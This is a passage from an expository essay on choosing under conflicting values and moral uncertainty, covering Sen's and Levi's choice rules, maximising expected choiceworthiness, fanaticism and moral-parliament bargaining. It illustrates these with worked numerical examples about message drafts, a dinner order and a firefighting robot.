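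- It is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other, so that their scores are equal at every weight.
- It has a preference gap if neither is at least as good as the other.

Preference is thus agreement among all the rankings. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe the same construction in multi-criteria decision theory, where analysts combine rankings by keeping only the comparisons that all of them share. The resulting preferences are transitive. If X scores at least as high as Y at every weight, and Y at least as high as Z, then X scores at least as high as Z at every weight. An overseer that reasons this way therefore cannot have cyclic preferences, however wide its range of weights. Because the scores change linearly with *w*, the overseer only needs to compare two drafts at the ends of the range, 0.3 and 0.7.

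The set of weights can shrink as the overseer judges other cases. Suppose it prefers a draft with 8 for candour and 4 for kindness to one with 5 and 7. Their totals are 4 + 4*w* and 7 − 2*w*, so this judgment rules out every weight of 0.5 or less. A-plus now beats B at every remaining weight. A and B are still unranked, because their threshold is 5/9 and there are still weights on both sides of it. Cailloux and Destercke call such methods robust. The analyst starts with many possible models of a person's preferences, discards those that conflict with what the person has said, and relies only on conclusions that hold in all the rest.

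One reason not to press the overseer for an exact weight at the start is that the answer may depend on how one asks. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues on two plans for a polluted beach. One plan cleaned it completely for $750,000 a year, and the other cleaned it partly for $250,000. When the experimenters asked 104 people to choose, 48% chose the complete clean-up. They asked 170 others to state the figure that would make the two plans equally attractive, and only 12% of those answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up. Both questions should reveal the same trade-off between money and clean sand. The different results suggest that many of the participants had no exact trade-off, although the experiment cannot show that they would still have lacked one after careful reflection.

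### Maximal drafts and E-admissible drafts

The textbook rule of rational choice is to pick an optimal option, one that is at least as good as every alternative. Neither A nor B meets this standard. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a weaker rule, which requires only a maximal option, meaning that no other available option is preferred to it. A and B are both maximal, so the overseer may send either. Sen illustrated the rule with Buridan's ass, which starved while deciding between two haystacks. In the version that interested him, the ass could not rank the haystacks. Either haystack was a maximal choice, but starving was not, because it was worse than both.

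With two options, Sen's rule and the one Levi favoured give the same answers, but with three they can differ. Suppose the overseer replaces the old draft C, which was worse than B at every weight, with a new C written as a compromise. The new C scores 6 for candour and 6 for kindness, so its total is 6 whatever the weight.

| Weight on candour | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
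| 0.3 | 4.8 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| 5/9 | 6.33 | 6.33 | 6.0 |
| 0.7 | 7.2 | 5.9 | 6.0 |

Neither A nor B beats C at every weight, because C is ahead of A when *w* is below 0.5 and ahead of B when *w* is above two-thirds. C is therefore maximal, and Sen's rule allows the overseer to send it. But at every weight in the range, either A or B scores more than 6. Levi would exclude C because it is not E-admissible, meaning that it is not best on any ranking the overseer has left open. In *Hard Choices*, Levi calls this test V-admissibility when the conflict is between values. E-admissibility also covers agents who are unsure what probabilities to use.

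Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, defends the stricter rule with an example about the Iraq War. George wants to keep troops in Iraq, Tony wants to withdraw them at once, and both rank a phased withdrawal second. They must act together, and they agree to start from what they have in common. Suppose each thinks the phased withdrawal is closer to his worst option than to his best. Then it is not the best option on either man's view or on any average of the two. It is still maximal, because neither of the other options is better on both views. Levi thought a theory that permits it weakens the standards of rational choice too much.

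His reason rests on what it means to suspend judgment between two ways of evaluating options. As Stewart explains in *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier*, an agent in suspense treats each way as permissible to use and makes only judgments that at least one of them supports. The overseer might defend sending A by citing a weight of 0.65, and sending B by citing a weight of 0.4, but it has no weight to cite for sending C. It can say only that C is not worse than A and not worse than B, using a different weight for each comparison.

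The arithmetic supports Levi in another way. Suppose the overseer rolls a die and sends A on a 1 or a 2, and B otherwise. The expected mark for candour is a third of 9 plus two-thirds of 5, or 6.33, and the expected mark for kindness is a third of 3 plus two-thirds of 8, also 6.33. Both are higher than C's marks, so the lottery beats C at every weight, although neither A nor B does so alone.

A defender of C may answer that the patient will receive one message, not an average, and that the die gives him a one-in-three chance of a draft that scores only 3 for kindness. This is a fair point, but it is a reason to change the scores. If a balanced message is better than a lopsided one with the same total, the overseer cares about balance as well as candour and kindness, and should score the drafts on all three. C might then come out best at some weights, and Levi's rule would allow it.

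The rule does not count against compromise in general, either. Suppose draft D scores 7 for candour and 6 for kindness, a total of 6 + *w*. It is the best of the four drafts when *w* is between 0.5 and 0.6, so it is E-admissible, although B beats it at 0.3 and A beats it at 0.7. D qualifies because the overseer's range includes the weights in the middle. If the set contained only 0.3 and 0.7, as it might if two colleagues had each contributed one, D would be excluded. Levi required the set to contain every average of the weights in it, which admits good compromises. He reports that Seidenfeld and two co-authors, who also accept E-admissibility, reject this requirement.

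Levi offered a quick test for telling the two kinds of compromise apart. An intermediate option is second worst, and therefore inadmissible, if it lies less than halfway from the worst option to the best on both extreme views. D lies more than halfway at both ends of the range. The test misses some bad compromises, such as C. At a weight of 0.3, C is just above the midpoint between A and B (6.0 against 5.95), but at 0.7 it is so far below the midpoint that no weight in between makes it the best option.

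Under Levi's rule, an option can be admissible in every pairwise comparison but inadmissible when all the options are available, a consequence that many theorists dislike. C is admissible when only A and C are available, since it is better than A when *w* is below 0.5. It is also admissible when only B and C are available, but not when all three are. An overseer that follows Levi's rule therefore cannot find out which drafts it may send by comparing them two at a time. Stewart gives a parallel case with bets on an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or blue in unknown proportion. A bet that pays $1.50 for certain is admissible against a bet that pays $3 on red or blue, and against one that pays $3 on red or yellow, but not against both together, because whatever the proportion, at least one of the other bets is worth $2 or more on average. The example makes the consequence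 look less like a defect, because someone offered only one of the risky bets may reasonably fear that it is the bad one, while someone offered both knows that they can't both be bad.

### The test of security

E-admissibility still leaves the overseer with A and B. Levi allowed a second test to choose among the options that pass the first. One such test is security, which selects the option with the best worst case. Over the overseer's range, A can score as low as 4.8 and B as low as 5.9, so security selects B.

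The order of the two tests matters. C never scores less than 6, so an overseer that applied the security test to all three drafts would send C. Under Levi's scheme, the first test has already ruled C out. A cautious overseer may not see why, but Levi would answer that caution is for choosing between options that some permissible view recommends, and none recommends C.

Adding the second test produces stranger patterns of choice than E-admissibility does alone. When the overseer has only B and C to choose from, both are admissible, and it sends C, which is slightly more secure. When A is also available, C becomes inadmissible and the overseer sends B, so adding a draft it doesn't send changes its choice. This violates Sen's property α, which requires that an option an agent may choose from a larger menu remain permissible when other options are removed. Stewart notes that two-stage rules of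 this kind violate prominent consistency conditions. Whether the switch is irrational depends on whether A's presence gives the overseer a relevant reason for it. On Levi's view it does, because C was defensible only as the best draft at high weights on candour, and A is better at those weights.

Security also has to assume that a point means the same on both rankings, because it compares A's score at a weight of 0.3 with B's score at 0.7. The rest of the theory does not need this assumption. It is plausible here because the weights always add up to 1 and the marks are out of 10, but much less plausible when the rankings come from theories that measure value in very different ways.

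### Whether a permitted choice is a justified one

Some critics think Sen's rule not only admits too many compromises but also fails to justify a choice even when there are only two options. In *Optimization and Beyond*, Jitendranath uses the example of Sophie's choice between her children. Neither option is better, so each is maximal, and by Sen's rule she has a rationally justified choice. Jitendranath finds this hard to believe because he considers her situation a paradigm of a hard choice, which he defines as a situation where no choice is rationally justified.

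He also argues formally that if Sen's rule is right, no choice is ever hard. His premise is that adding an option to a menu cannot create a hard choice if the original menu presents none and choosing between the agent's pick from it and the new option would not be hard either. Any two options include at least one that is maximal, so under Sen's rule no choice between two options is hard. A longer menu can be built from two options by adding one at a time, so no choice from a longer menu is hard either.

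Jitendranath doesn't discuss Levi's rule, but the complaint about Sophie applies to it too, since saving either child is best on some permissible view. The complaint is convincing if a justified choice requires a reason to pick one option over the other. Neither rule provides such a reason, but both can still separate the options an agent may take from those it may not. Sophie's choice is hard in the ordinary sense whichever child she saves, but she has every reason to reject the third option, letting both die.

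### The monist's objection

A monist, who believes that there is only one basic value, will argue that the overseer's own preferences undermine pluralism. Over its whole range of weights, the overseer prefers B to a draft with 7 for candour and 3 for kindness, so it accepts that five points of kindness make up for the loss of two points of candour. The monist argues that this exchange would be arbitrary if the two qualities had nothing in common. If it is not arbitrary, both must contribute to something else, such as the patient's welfare, and each draft must contribute a definite amount of it. Either one draft contributes more or they contribute the same, and the gap in the overseer's ranking means only that it doesn't know which.

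A pluralist can accept trade-offs between values without accepting an exact rate of exchange. Suppose an overseer gives candour a weight between 0.3 and 0.7 and gives kindness the rest. A point of candour is then worth between 0.43 and 2.33 points of kindness. These limits make some exchanges clearly good and others clearly bad, but leave many undecided.

A comparison also needs a respect in which to compare, which Chang calls the "covering consideration". Paris may be better than Slough for a romantic weekend, but it is not better without qualification. Similarly, the overseer is comparing A and B as answers to this patient. But naming the respect does not turn it into a single quantity. Broome includes every relevant value in one relation of overall betterness, including filial duty and national honour in the case of Sartre's student, and still finds options that the relation does not definitely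 rank.

The patient's welfare also has parts that can conflict. It includes both being able to plan the months he has left and not being frightened tonight. A clear prognosis helps with the first and a gentle message with the second, so the overseer can repeat the small-improvement argument with these two goods in place of candour and kindness. To block the argument permanently, the monist needs a value with no parts to weigh against each other, and even pleasure, the usual candidate, varies in both intensity and duration.

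A monist can still coherently say that there is a correct rate at every stage and that nobody knows it. If one rate is correct and the others are mistaken, it makes sense to ask how likely each is to be correct.

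## Weighing moral theories by how likely each is

Asking how likely each weight is to be correct turns a value conflict into a case of moral uncertainty. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory or principle is correct, rather than about the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) counts doubt about whether kindness matters more than honesty as moral uncertainty, so its framework covers the case of the overseer and its drafts. The agent gives each theory a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and the credences add up to 1.

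Suppose the overseer decides that the correct weight on candour is either 0.4 or 0.65, and gives each a credence of 50%. A draft's expected score is then its score at the average weight, 0.525. B beats A by 6.425 to 6.15, and A-plus, the slightly improved version of A, beats B with 6.65. The preference gap has gone, and a small improvement is now enough to change the choice. The two weights still favour different drafts, but the overseer has had to say how likely each weight is, which it earlier declined to do. The choice depends on those credences. With 70% credence in 0.4, B would beat A-plus.

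### Three rules for Kira's dinner

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) uses a dinner order to compare the main rules for choosing when unsure which moral theory is right. Kira can have pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. The pie would be best for her welfare and the curry worst. She divides her credence among four theories. Human Welfare counts only the welfare of humans. Vertebrate Welfare also counts the welfare of pigs but treats that of clams as negligible, and Animal Welfare counts all three. No Pork absolutely prohibits eating pork and permits either of the other dishes.

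| Is the dish permissible? | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Total credence that it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Yes | No | No | No | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | No | Yes | No | Yes | 50% |
| Lentil curry | No | No | Yes | Yes | 30% |

According to *My Favourite Theory*, Kira should do what is permissible under the theory she finds most likely. That theory is Human Welfare, so she should order the pork pie. According to *My Favourite Option*, she should choose the option most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine.

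The remaining rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, also takes account of how much is at stake. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option, expressed as a number. Write C(T) for Kira's credence in theory T and CW(X, T) for the choiceworthiness of option X on that theory. The expected choiceworthiness of X is the sum, over all the theories, of credence times choiceworthiness:

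EC(X) = C(T₁) × CW(X, T₁) + C(T₂) × CW(X, T₂) + …

Newberry and Ord give no numbers and claim only that this rule would plausibly favour the curry. To see how it could, suppose the pie, the linguine and the curry are worth 3, 2 and 1 points to Kira. Suppose also that the harm to the pig counts for 30 points and the harm to the clams for 20, on the theories where those harms count, and that eating pork scores −100 on No Pork.

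| Choiceworthiness | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | 3 | −27 | −27 | −100 | −29.6 |
| Linguine with clams | 2 | 2 | −18 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Lentil curry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The curry scores higher overall, although Kira thinks it 70% likely that ordering it is wrong. The linguine is better by one point under Human Welfare and Vertebrate Welfare, while the curry is better by 19 under Animal Welfare. Weighted by likelihood, the curry's advantage is 1.9 points (10% of 19) and the linguine's is 0.7 (70% of 1). The linguine would score higher if the harm to the clams counted for less than 8 points.

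### Counting theories and weighing stakes

My Favourite Theory is easy to apply, and Kira never has to compare a wrong on one theory with a wrong on another. But its verdict depends on how she counts theories. If she notices that Human Welfare comes in two versions, which differ only over future generations, and finds them equally plausible, each has a credence of 20%. Vertebrate Welfare then becomes her favourite and the verdict switches to the linguine, although she has learned nothing relevant to dinner. In Newberry and Ord's example, someone is 90% confident in utilitarianism, roughly the view that we ought to maximise total well-being, but divides that confidence equally among ten variants. Each variant has 9% and egoism has 10%, so under the rule this person should follow egoism.

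Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, answer that two theories count as one if the agent is certain she will never face a situation where they give different instructions. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people can rarely be certain of that, so even their favourite theory will have a tiny credence. Someone might have 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. The rule would require her to follow utilitarianism even when all 98 versions agreed that doing so was wrong.

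My Favourite Theory also ignores stakes. In *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, Barry and Tomlin (2016) describe a woman who is 51% confident that abortion is permissible but believes that, if wrong, it is a serious wrong akin to murder. She is sure that continuing her pregnancy would be permissible. Under My Favourite Theory, the abortion is permissible and her 49% credence that it is wrong is irrelevant, which Barry and Tomlin find highly implausible. People would not normally run a 49% risk of doing something that bad if their uncertainty were about facts.

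My Favourite Option gives the answer Barry and Tomlin want, because continuing the pregnancy is certain to be permissible. It also avoids the counting problem, since splitting a theory in two leaves the total credence behind each option unchanged. But it fails when the safe option is slightly wrong. In a case from MacAskill and colleagues, Susan must decide how to divide a drug between a human patient and a chimpanzee, and is 50% confident that chimpanzees' welfare matters. Giving all the drug to either patient would be permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. Splitting it would be slightly wrong on both, so Susan is certain that it is wrong and My Favourite Option rules it out. Yet if an extreme wrong scores −10 and a slight one −1, splitting has an expected choiceworthiness of −1, compared with −5 for each alternative.

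Levi's test from the previous section would also allow Susan to split the drug. Splitting is not best on either view, but it is best on many averages of the two, and Levi allowed these averages as further ways of evaluating the options. Any option that maximises expected choiceworthiness is best on at least one such average. Susan's credences select one average, whereas Levi leaves the whole set open.

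The main positive argument for maximising expected choiceworthiness is that it treats moral uncertainty like any other kind. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who would never eat a person but is unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. If factual and moral doubts required different rules, she might have reason to do a lot of research into which kind of doubt she had, which seems bizarre. It can make sense to assign probabilities to moral theories even if each theory is necessarily true or necessarily false. Claims about the thousandth digit of π are also necessarily true or false, but someone who hasn't worked it out can sensibly pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7.

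### Putting theories on the same scale

Kira's −100 raises a problem that digits of π and amounts of money don't, which is where the number comes from. No Pork forbids pork, but it doesn't specify how many points of enjoyment the prohibition is worth. Even a more quantitative theory usually settles only the relative sizes of the differences between options. If all its scores are multiplied by the same positive number, the new scores describe the theory equally well, but they can change what Kira should order. For example, if she divides every Animal Welfare score by ten, the linguine beats the curry by 1.22 to 0.71.

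MacAskill and colleagues show that taking something two theories agree about as a common unit gives inconsistent answers. Saving a life might seem a suitable unit for utilitarians and prioritarians, since both hold that saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one. But suppose a utilitarian values a life at its length in years, a prioritarian values it at the square root of that length, and a drug would give a patient nine more years. If the patient is 16, the gain is 9 points to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 point to the prioritarian. If the patient is 64, the gain is still 9 to the utilitarian but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian. Equating the two theories' values for the drug therefore makes one prioritarian point worth 9 utilitarian points for the younger patient and about 16.5 for the older one.

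If there is no fact about how one theory's values compare with another's, an agent can still scale the theories so that each has the influence its credence warrants. Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory's best option as equally good and every theory's worst option as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues instead propose equalising the variance of each theory's scores, a measure of spread calculated as the average squared distance from the mean.

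For example, suppose there are ten options. On a graded theory, one option scores 8, four score 5, four score 3 and one scores 0. On a rule-based theory, the five permitted options score 8 and the five forbidden ones score 0. Both theories have a range of 8 and a mean of 4, but the graded theory has a variance of 4 and the rule-based theory has a variance of 16, because all its scores are at one extreme or the other. Halving the rule-based theory's scores makes the variances equal.

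Suppose an agent with 75% credence in the graded theory must choose between a forbidden option that scores 5 on that theory and a permitted one that scores 3.

| | Expected score with equal ranges | Expected score with equal variances |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden option | 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.75 | 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.75 |
| Permitted option | 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 8 = 4.25 | 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.25 |

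Scaling the theories to have equal ranges favours obeying the rule, while scaling them to have equal variances favours breaking it. MacAskill and colleagues think equal ranges give far too much influence to theories that sort everything into two classes. On Lockhart's scaling, an absolute prohibition on lying could make one lie as bad as the worst thing in a limited version of utilitarianism, such as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. A 1% credence in the prohibition would then be enough to stop someone from lying to a murderer to save her own family.

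Their case for variance also rests on a general argument, in addition to examples. A theory that scores all options equally never affects a decision, so a theory's influence can be measured by how far its scores are from being equal. By this measure, theories with the same variance have the same influence.

Equalising the influence of moral theories is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't show how much is at stake under each one. MacAskill and colleagues use it only for theories that have no real comparison. For other theories, the reasons behind them may help with the comparison. Someone who used to favour her family might come to think that everyone matters equally, either by raising strangers to the importance of her family or by lowering her family to that of strangers. She gives everyone equal weight in both cases, but the stakes are much higher if she raised the strangers. *Rationality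 and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) builds a general approach on this idea, comparing theories by their content and the claims that justify it, as well as by the values they assign.

Variance also depends on which options one includes. If Kira rescales her theories for each menu, adding a dish she would never order can change how the other dishes compare. Newberry and Ord mention conflicts with principles that forbid such effects as a cost of rescaling.

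### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

A method can also be too sensitive to stakes. Suppose Kira has a credence of one in a million in a theory on which eating lentils scores −10 million. That theory lowers the curry's expected score by 10 points, which is enough for the linguine to win. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, calls a decision theory fanatical if it would give up any certain finite gain for a chance, however tiny, of a sufficiently larger one.

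Infinite stakes make matters worse. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does slight harm. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism, on which lying scores +9.99, but has 1% credence in an absolute prohibition on lying. If breaking the prohibition scores minus infinity, the expected choiceworthiness of lying is also minus infinity, and it would be even if his credence in the prohibition were one in a million. But Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Then neither option has a finite score, and he cannot use expected choiceworthiness to choose between them.

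The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested either accepting such results or giving fanatical theories no more than an infinitesimal credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject both suggestions. On the usual understanding, a credence of zero means that no evidence could change the agent's mind, and even an infinitesimal credence seems overconfident when serious philosophers have held absolutist views. Their main reply is that the same problem arises outside moral uncertainty. Someone who gives any credence to an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers can enter faces it when deciding whether to go to church. A solution to that case should probably solve Doug's too.

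Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that this reply is open to serious doubt and that rescaling the theories does not solve the problem either. Rescaling might not be enough because equalising variance limits a theory's influence over all the options together, but not its influence over any single choice. If a theory condemns one option out of 10,001 and scores all the others equally, rescaling puts the condemned option 100 standard deviations below the mean, and this figure grows without limit as more options are added.

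Avoiding fanaticism altogether also has problems. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* argues that it conflicts with three very plausible principles, including the principle that preferences should not form cycles. Barrett defends a moderate view on the grounds that fanaticism is extremely counterintuitive. MacAskill and colleagues are right that ignoring moral uncertainty would not get rid of the problem, but this does little to help Doug decide whether to lie.

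### One incomparable theory among many

A theory can also cause trouble by failing to score the options. Suppose an agent has 99.99% credence in utilitarianism and 0.01% in a theory on which one person's well-being is never comparable with another's. She can save a hundred lives or prevent a different person's headache. On utilitarianism, saving the lives is a million times better. On the other theory, the two options are incomparable, so the formula has no scores to use from it.

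MacAskill and colleagues first consider filling in the gaps in every consistent way, and ranking one option above another only if it has greater expected choiceworthiness every time. The overseer used this method with its range of weights, and it works well for theories that leave only some options unranked, such as two good careers. But here one of the consistent ways gives the headache a trillion points and the lives one point. Even multiplied by 0.01%, the headache's points come to 100 million, far more than the million on the other side. The agent therefore cannot rank the options, and the same would happen in almost any decision. They call this infectious incomparability.

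They solve this by equalising the variances each time. The completion most opposed to utilitarianism then favours the headache by about one point, and utilitarianism favours the lives by about as much. With 0.01% credence in that completion and 99.99% in utilitarianism, the lives win easily, as they should.

The solution treats the two theories as having no common scale, which is sometimes hard to believe. Tarsney asked about a theory on which pleasure and beauty both matter but are absolutely incomparable. This theory surely agrees with utilitarianism about pleasure, so the two should share a scale for pleasure. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that one could instead equalise the variances of pleasure and beauty within the theory. This would let the agent decide, but only by giving her an exchange rate between pleasure and beauty, which are incomparable according to the theory.

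### Credences that depend on the situation

So far the credences have stayed the same whatever the options. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that they should vary with the circumstances and the action being considered. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin. The country is under blockade, so many people might die if the insulin is lost, but the robot has little time or computing power to predict whether the blockade will last. It starts with 0.6 credence in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rule that puts people in immediate danger first.

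Szabo and Modgil multiply the robot's credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 when it evaluates saving the insulin, because the prediction is unreliable. That credence falls from 0.6 to 0.06 while the other stays at 0.4, and scaling them to add up to 1 gives about 0.13 and 0.87. The robot keeps the original 0.6 and 0.4 when it evaluates saving the patient.

Szabo and Modgil prove that, under a broad class of rules for this method, an option can win even if every theory ranks it lower. Suppose saving the insulin scores 1 on one theory and 4 on another, while saving the patient scores 0 and 3. If the credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 when scoring the insulin, but 0.13 and 0.87 when scoring the patient, the expected scores are 2.2 and 2.61, so the patient wins. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox. In a well-known example, most of the largest departments at Berkeley admitted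 women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted women at a lower rate, largely because more women applied to the selective departments.

The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the choice, because if both theories favour saving the insulin, saving it is better whichever theory is true. The result also changes when 3 is subtracted from both of the other theory's scores, so that the insulin wins by 1 to 0. This subtraction shouldn't matter, since it leaves the difference between the options unchanged. If the credences were the same for both options, subtracting a constant could never change the ranking.

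Szabo and Modgil can reply that their credences represent how well supported a theory is and how well it suits the circumstances, not how likely it is to be true. But the robot's problem still seems to be about facts. It could keep its moral credences fixed and lower its estimate of how many lives the insulin would save.

### Moving the resolution up a level

Kira can maximise expected choiceworthiness without revising her moral beliefs. She can order the curry and still think Animal Welfare only 10% likely, and next week a different menu may lead her to side with another theory. In that sense her theories remain in conflict. But if they all rank every option and share a scale, the rule gives her a complete ranking of what to do. The conflict then affects her choice only through her credences and the scale she has chosen.

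Weighing moral theories by how likely each is only makes sense if the agent has something to be uncertain about. Wang's ethicists, who are certain that several weightings are permissible, can't say how likely each is to be the correct one, because they think there is no single correct one. Giving the weightings probabilities anyway would be no better than picking the midpoint. Similarly, Williams's Agamemnon does not doubt that he has both obligations. An agent who is unsure whether values are comparable can give some credence to a theory with gaps, but then has to decide what to do about the gaps.

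Kira may also be unsure which rule to use. She would eat a different dinner under each of the three rules, and she might reasonably split her confidence equally between My Favourite Option and maximising expected choiceworthiness. To choose between them she needs a further rule, and she may be unsure about that one too. The philosophers Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman have raised this regress objection against theories of moral uncertainty.

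MacAskill and colleagues reply that the regress need not be infinite. A person might be uncertain at any given level, but it does not follow that anyone could be uncertain at every level at once. They sketch a procedure in which the agent moves up the levels until she reaches one where she is not uncertain, then follows the theory she finds there. Someone who has never considered a level counts as not uncertain about it, so almost everyone will get an answer. Awkwardly, this also means that a person can reach an answer sooner by thinking less.

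They also point out that every account applies some rule even to people who doubt that rule. Someone might reject even "deal with uncertainty however you see fit". Theories of rational choice under factual uncertainty have the same problem, so the regress is not a special reason to ignore moral uncertainty. But an overseer that assigns credences to moral theories, and to the rules for weighing them, will still have to follow some rule that it has not weighed against the alternatives.

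## Moral parliaments and bargaining between theories

Maximising expected choiceworthiness only works if every theory's scores are on one scale. In the blog post *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested a method that uses the same credences but doesn't need a common scale. Each moral theory you find plausible sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, in numbers proportional to its probability. The delegates bargain, then vote, and you do what the parliament decides. In Bostrom's example, someone has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates mostly get their way, but the utilitarian delegates can give up influence on other issues in return for concessions on the few they care about most. The person might donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

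Bostrom, who was working on the problem with Toby Ord, called the moral parliament an underspecified metaphor. Newberry and Ord later turned it into something closer to a procedure.

### How the parliament decides

1. **Seats.** Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence. A parliament of 100 for Kira's dinner has 40 delegates for Human Welfare, 30 for Vertebrate Welfare, 10 for Animal Welfare and 20 for No Pork.
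2. **Motions.** Each motion is a question with a list of options. Newberry and Ord leave the choice of motions to common sense.
3. **Negotiation.** Delegates may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise.
4. **Voting.** Each delegate casts one vote for one option.
5. **The draw.** A lottery picks the winner, and each option's chance equals its share of the votes. This is called proportional chances voting.

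The lottery gives a majority a reason to negotiate. Suppose the overseer has 60% credence in a theory on which only candour matters and 40% in one on which only kindness matters. Draft A still scores 9 for candour and 3 for kindness, and draft B scores 5 and 8. Under ordinary majority voting, the 60 candour delegates could send A without negotiating. Under the lottery, B has a 40% chance of being chosen, so the candour delegates can expect only 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 5 = 7.4 points of candour. The kindness delegates can expect 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5 points of kindness.

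Suppose someone rewrites draft D, the compromise from an earlier section, so that it scores 7.5 for candour and 6 for kindness. Both groups do better with D than with the lottery, so they all vote for it and it is certain to win. But if the candour delegates held 70% of the seats, they could expect 7.8 points from the lottery and would prefer it to D.

Newberry and Ord adopt Bostrom's earlier proposal that the delegates believe a lottery will decide, while the option with the most votes actually wins. Without this pretence, the agent would occasionally do something that almost every delegate opposed. Real politicians would soon notice the pretence, but the theory can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. However, the minority is then protected only if the delegates reach a deal. If the 70 candour delegates and the 30 kindness delegates fail to agree, A wins outright, and the kindness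 delegates get 3 points instead of the 4.5 they expected.

Newberry and Ord think Kira's parliament would probably choose the lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. The scores in the previous section make this less obvious. The Human Welfare delegates give the pie 3, their highest score, and the curry 1. If dinner is the only motion, they lose by giving up the pie. To accept the curry, they would need to get something in return on another motion, or to face a threat that the other delegates will vote for a dish they like even less than the curry.

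### The Nash bargaining solution

"The delegates negotiate" doesn't say what they will agree to. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, answer this with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It starts from a disagreement point, written *d*, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. Only options that leave no theory worse off than *d* are eligible. Among those, the agent chooses the option X with the largest product of gains, with each gain raised to the power of the theory's credence:

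N(X) = [CW(X, T₁) − CW(*d*, T₁)]^C(T₁) × [CW(X, T₂) − CW(*d*, T₂)]^C(T₂) × …

The exponents make this the "asymmetric" version of the solution. They give a more probable theory more influence, and they keep the outcome the same if a theory is split into two identical copies.

Suppose the candour and kindness theories each have a credence of 50%, and the overseer tosses a coin between A and B if the talks fail. On average, the toss is worth 7 points of candour and 5.5 of kindness, so the disagreement point is (7, 5.5).

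| Option | Candour | Kindness | Gain in candour | Gain in kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 7 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 9 | 3 | 2 | −2.5 |
| B | 5 | 8 | −2 | 2.5 |
| D | 7.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A and B are ineligible because each does worse than the coin toss on one theory. D does better than the coin toss on both, and the product of its gains is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Applying the exponents turns this into its square root, 0.5, but doesn't change the ranking. Mixing D with A or B in a lottery only lowers the product, so both groups of delegates accept D. The earlier version of D scored 7 for candour, and would have given the candour delegates no more than the coin toss did.

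D also has the highest expected choiceworthiness, with 6.75 points against 6.5 for B and 6 for A. If the candour marks were out of 100 instead of 10, A's expected score would be 46.5 and D's only 40.5, so A would rank first. The Nash solution would still be D, because the change multiplies every product by the same amount. This insensitivity to scale is the main attraction of bargaining for anyone who doubts that theories have a common scale.

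If the credence in candour rises to 70%, failed talks would lead to a 70:30 lottery between A and B, worth 7.8 points to the candour delegates and 4.5 to the others. The candour delegates would then reject D alone, which gives them 7.5. The Nash solution is another lottery, with a 59% chance of D and a 41% chance of A. It is worth about 8.1 and 4.8, so both groups gain. But if delegates in Newberry and Ord's parliament agreed to divide their votes this way, D would have the most votes and would win outright. The candour delegates would get less than the 7.8 they could have expected without a deal, so the pretence can hurt a majority as well as a minority.

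### What happens if the talks fail

When people bargain over wages, there is usually a fact about what will happen if they don't agree. With moral theories there isn't, because nobody is really bargaining. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates for the disagreement point:

- the worst available result for each theory
- a lottery that gives each theory's favourite option a chance equal to its credence, as in the examples above
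- something fixed independently of the options, such as doing nothing

The choice matters because a side with little to lose if bargaining fails is in a stronger position. Greaves's slides, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, use the lottery. Oddly, when there are only two options and the theories rank them in opposite ways, the solution is always the lottery itself, because no deal can improve on it for both theories. Under this approach, someone who is 90% confident that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong, should eat meat with 90% probability. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness would probably mean not eating it, because much more is at stake if it is wrong.

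Greaves also points out that the method stops working if the agent has any credence in a theory on which all options are equally good. No option can be a gain on that theory, so one factor is always zero and so is the product. Under expected choiceworthiness, such a theory has no effect.

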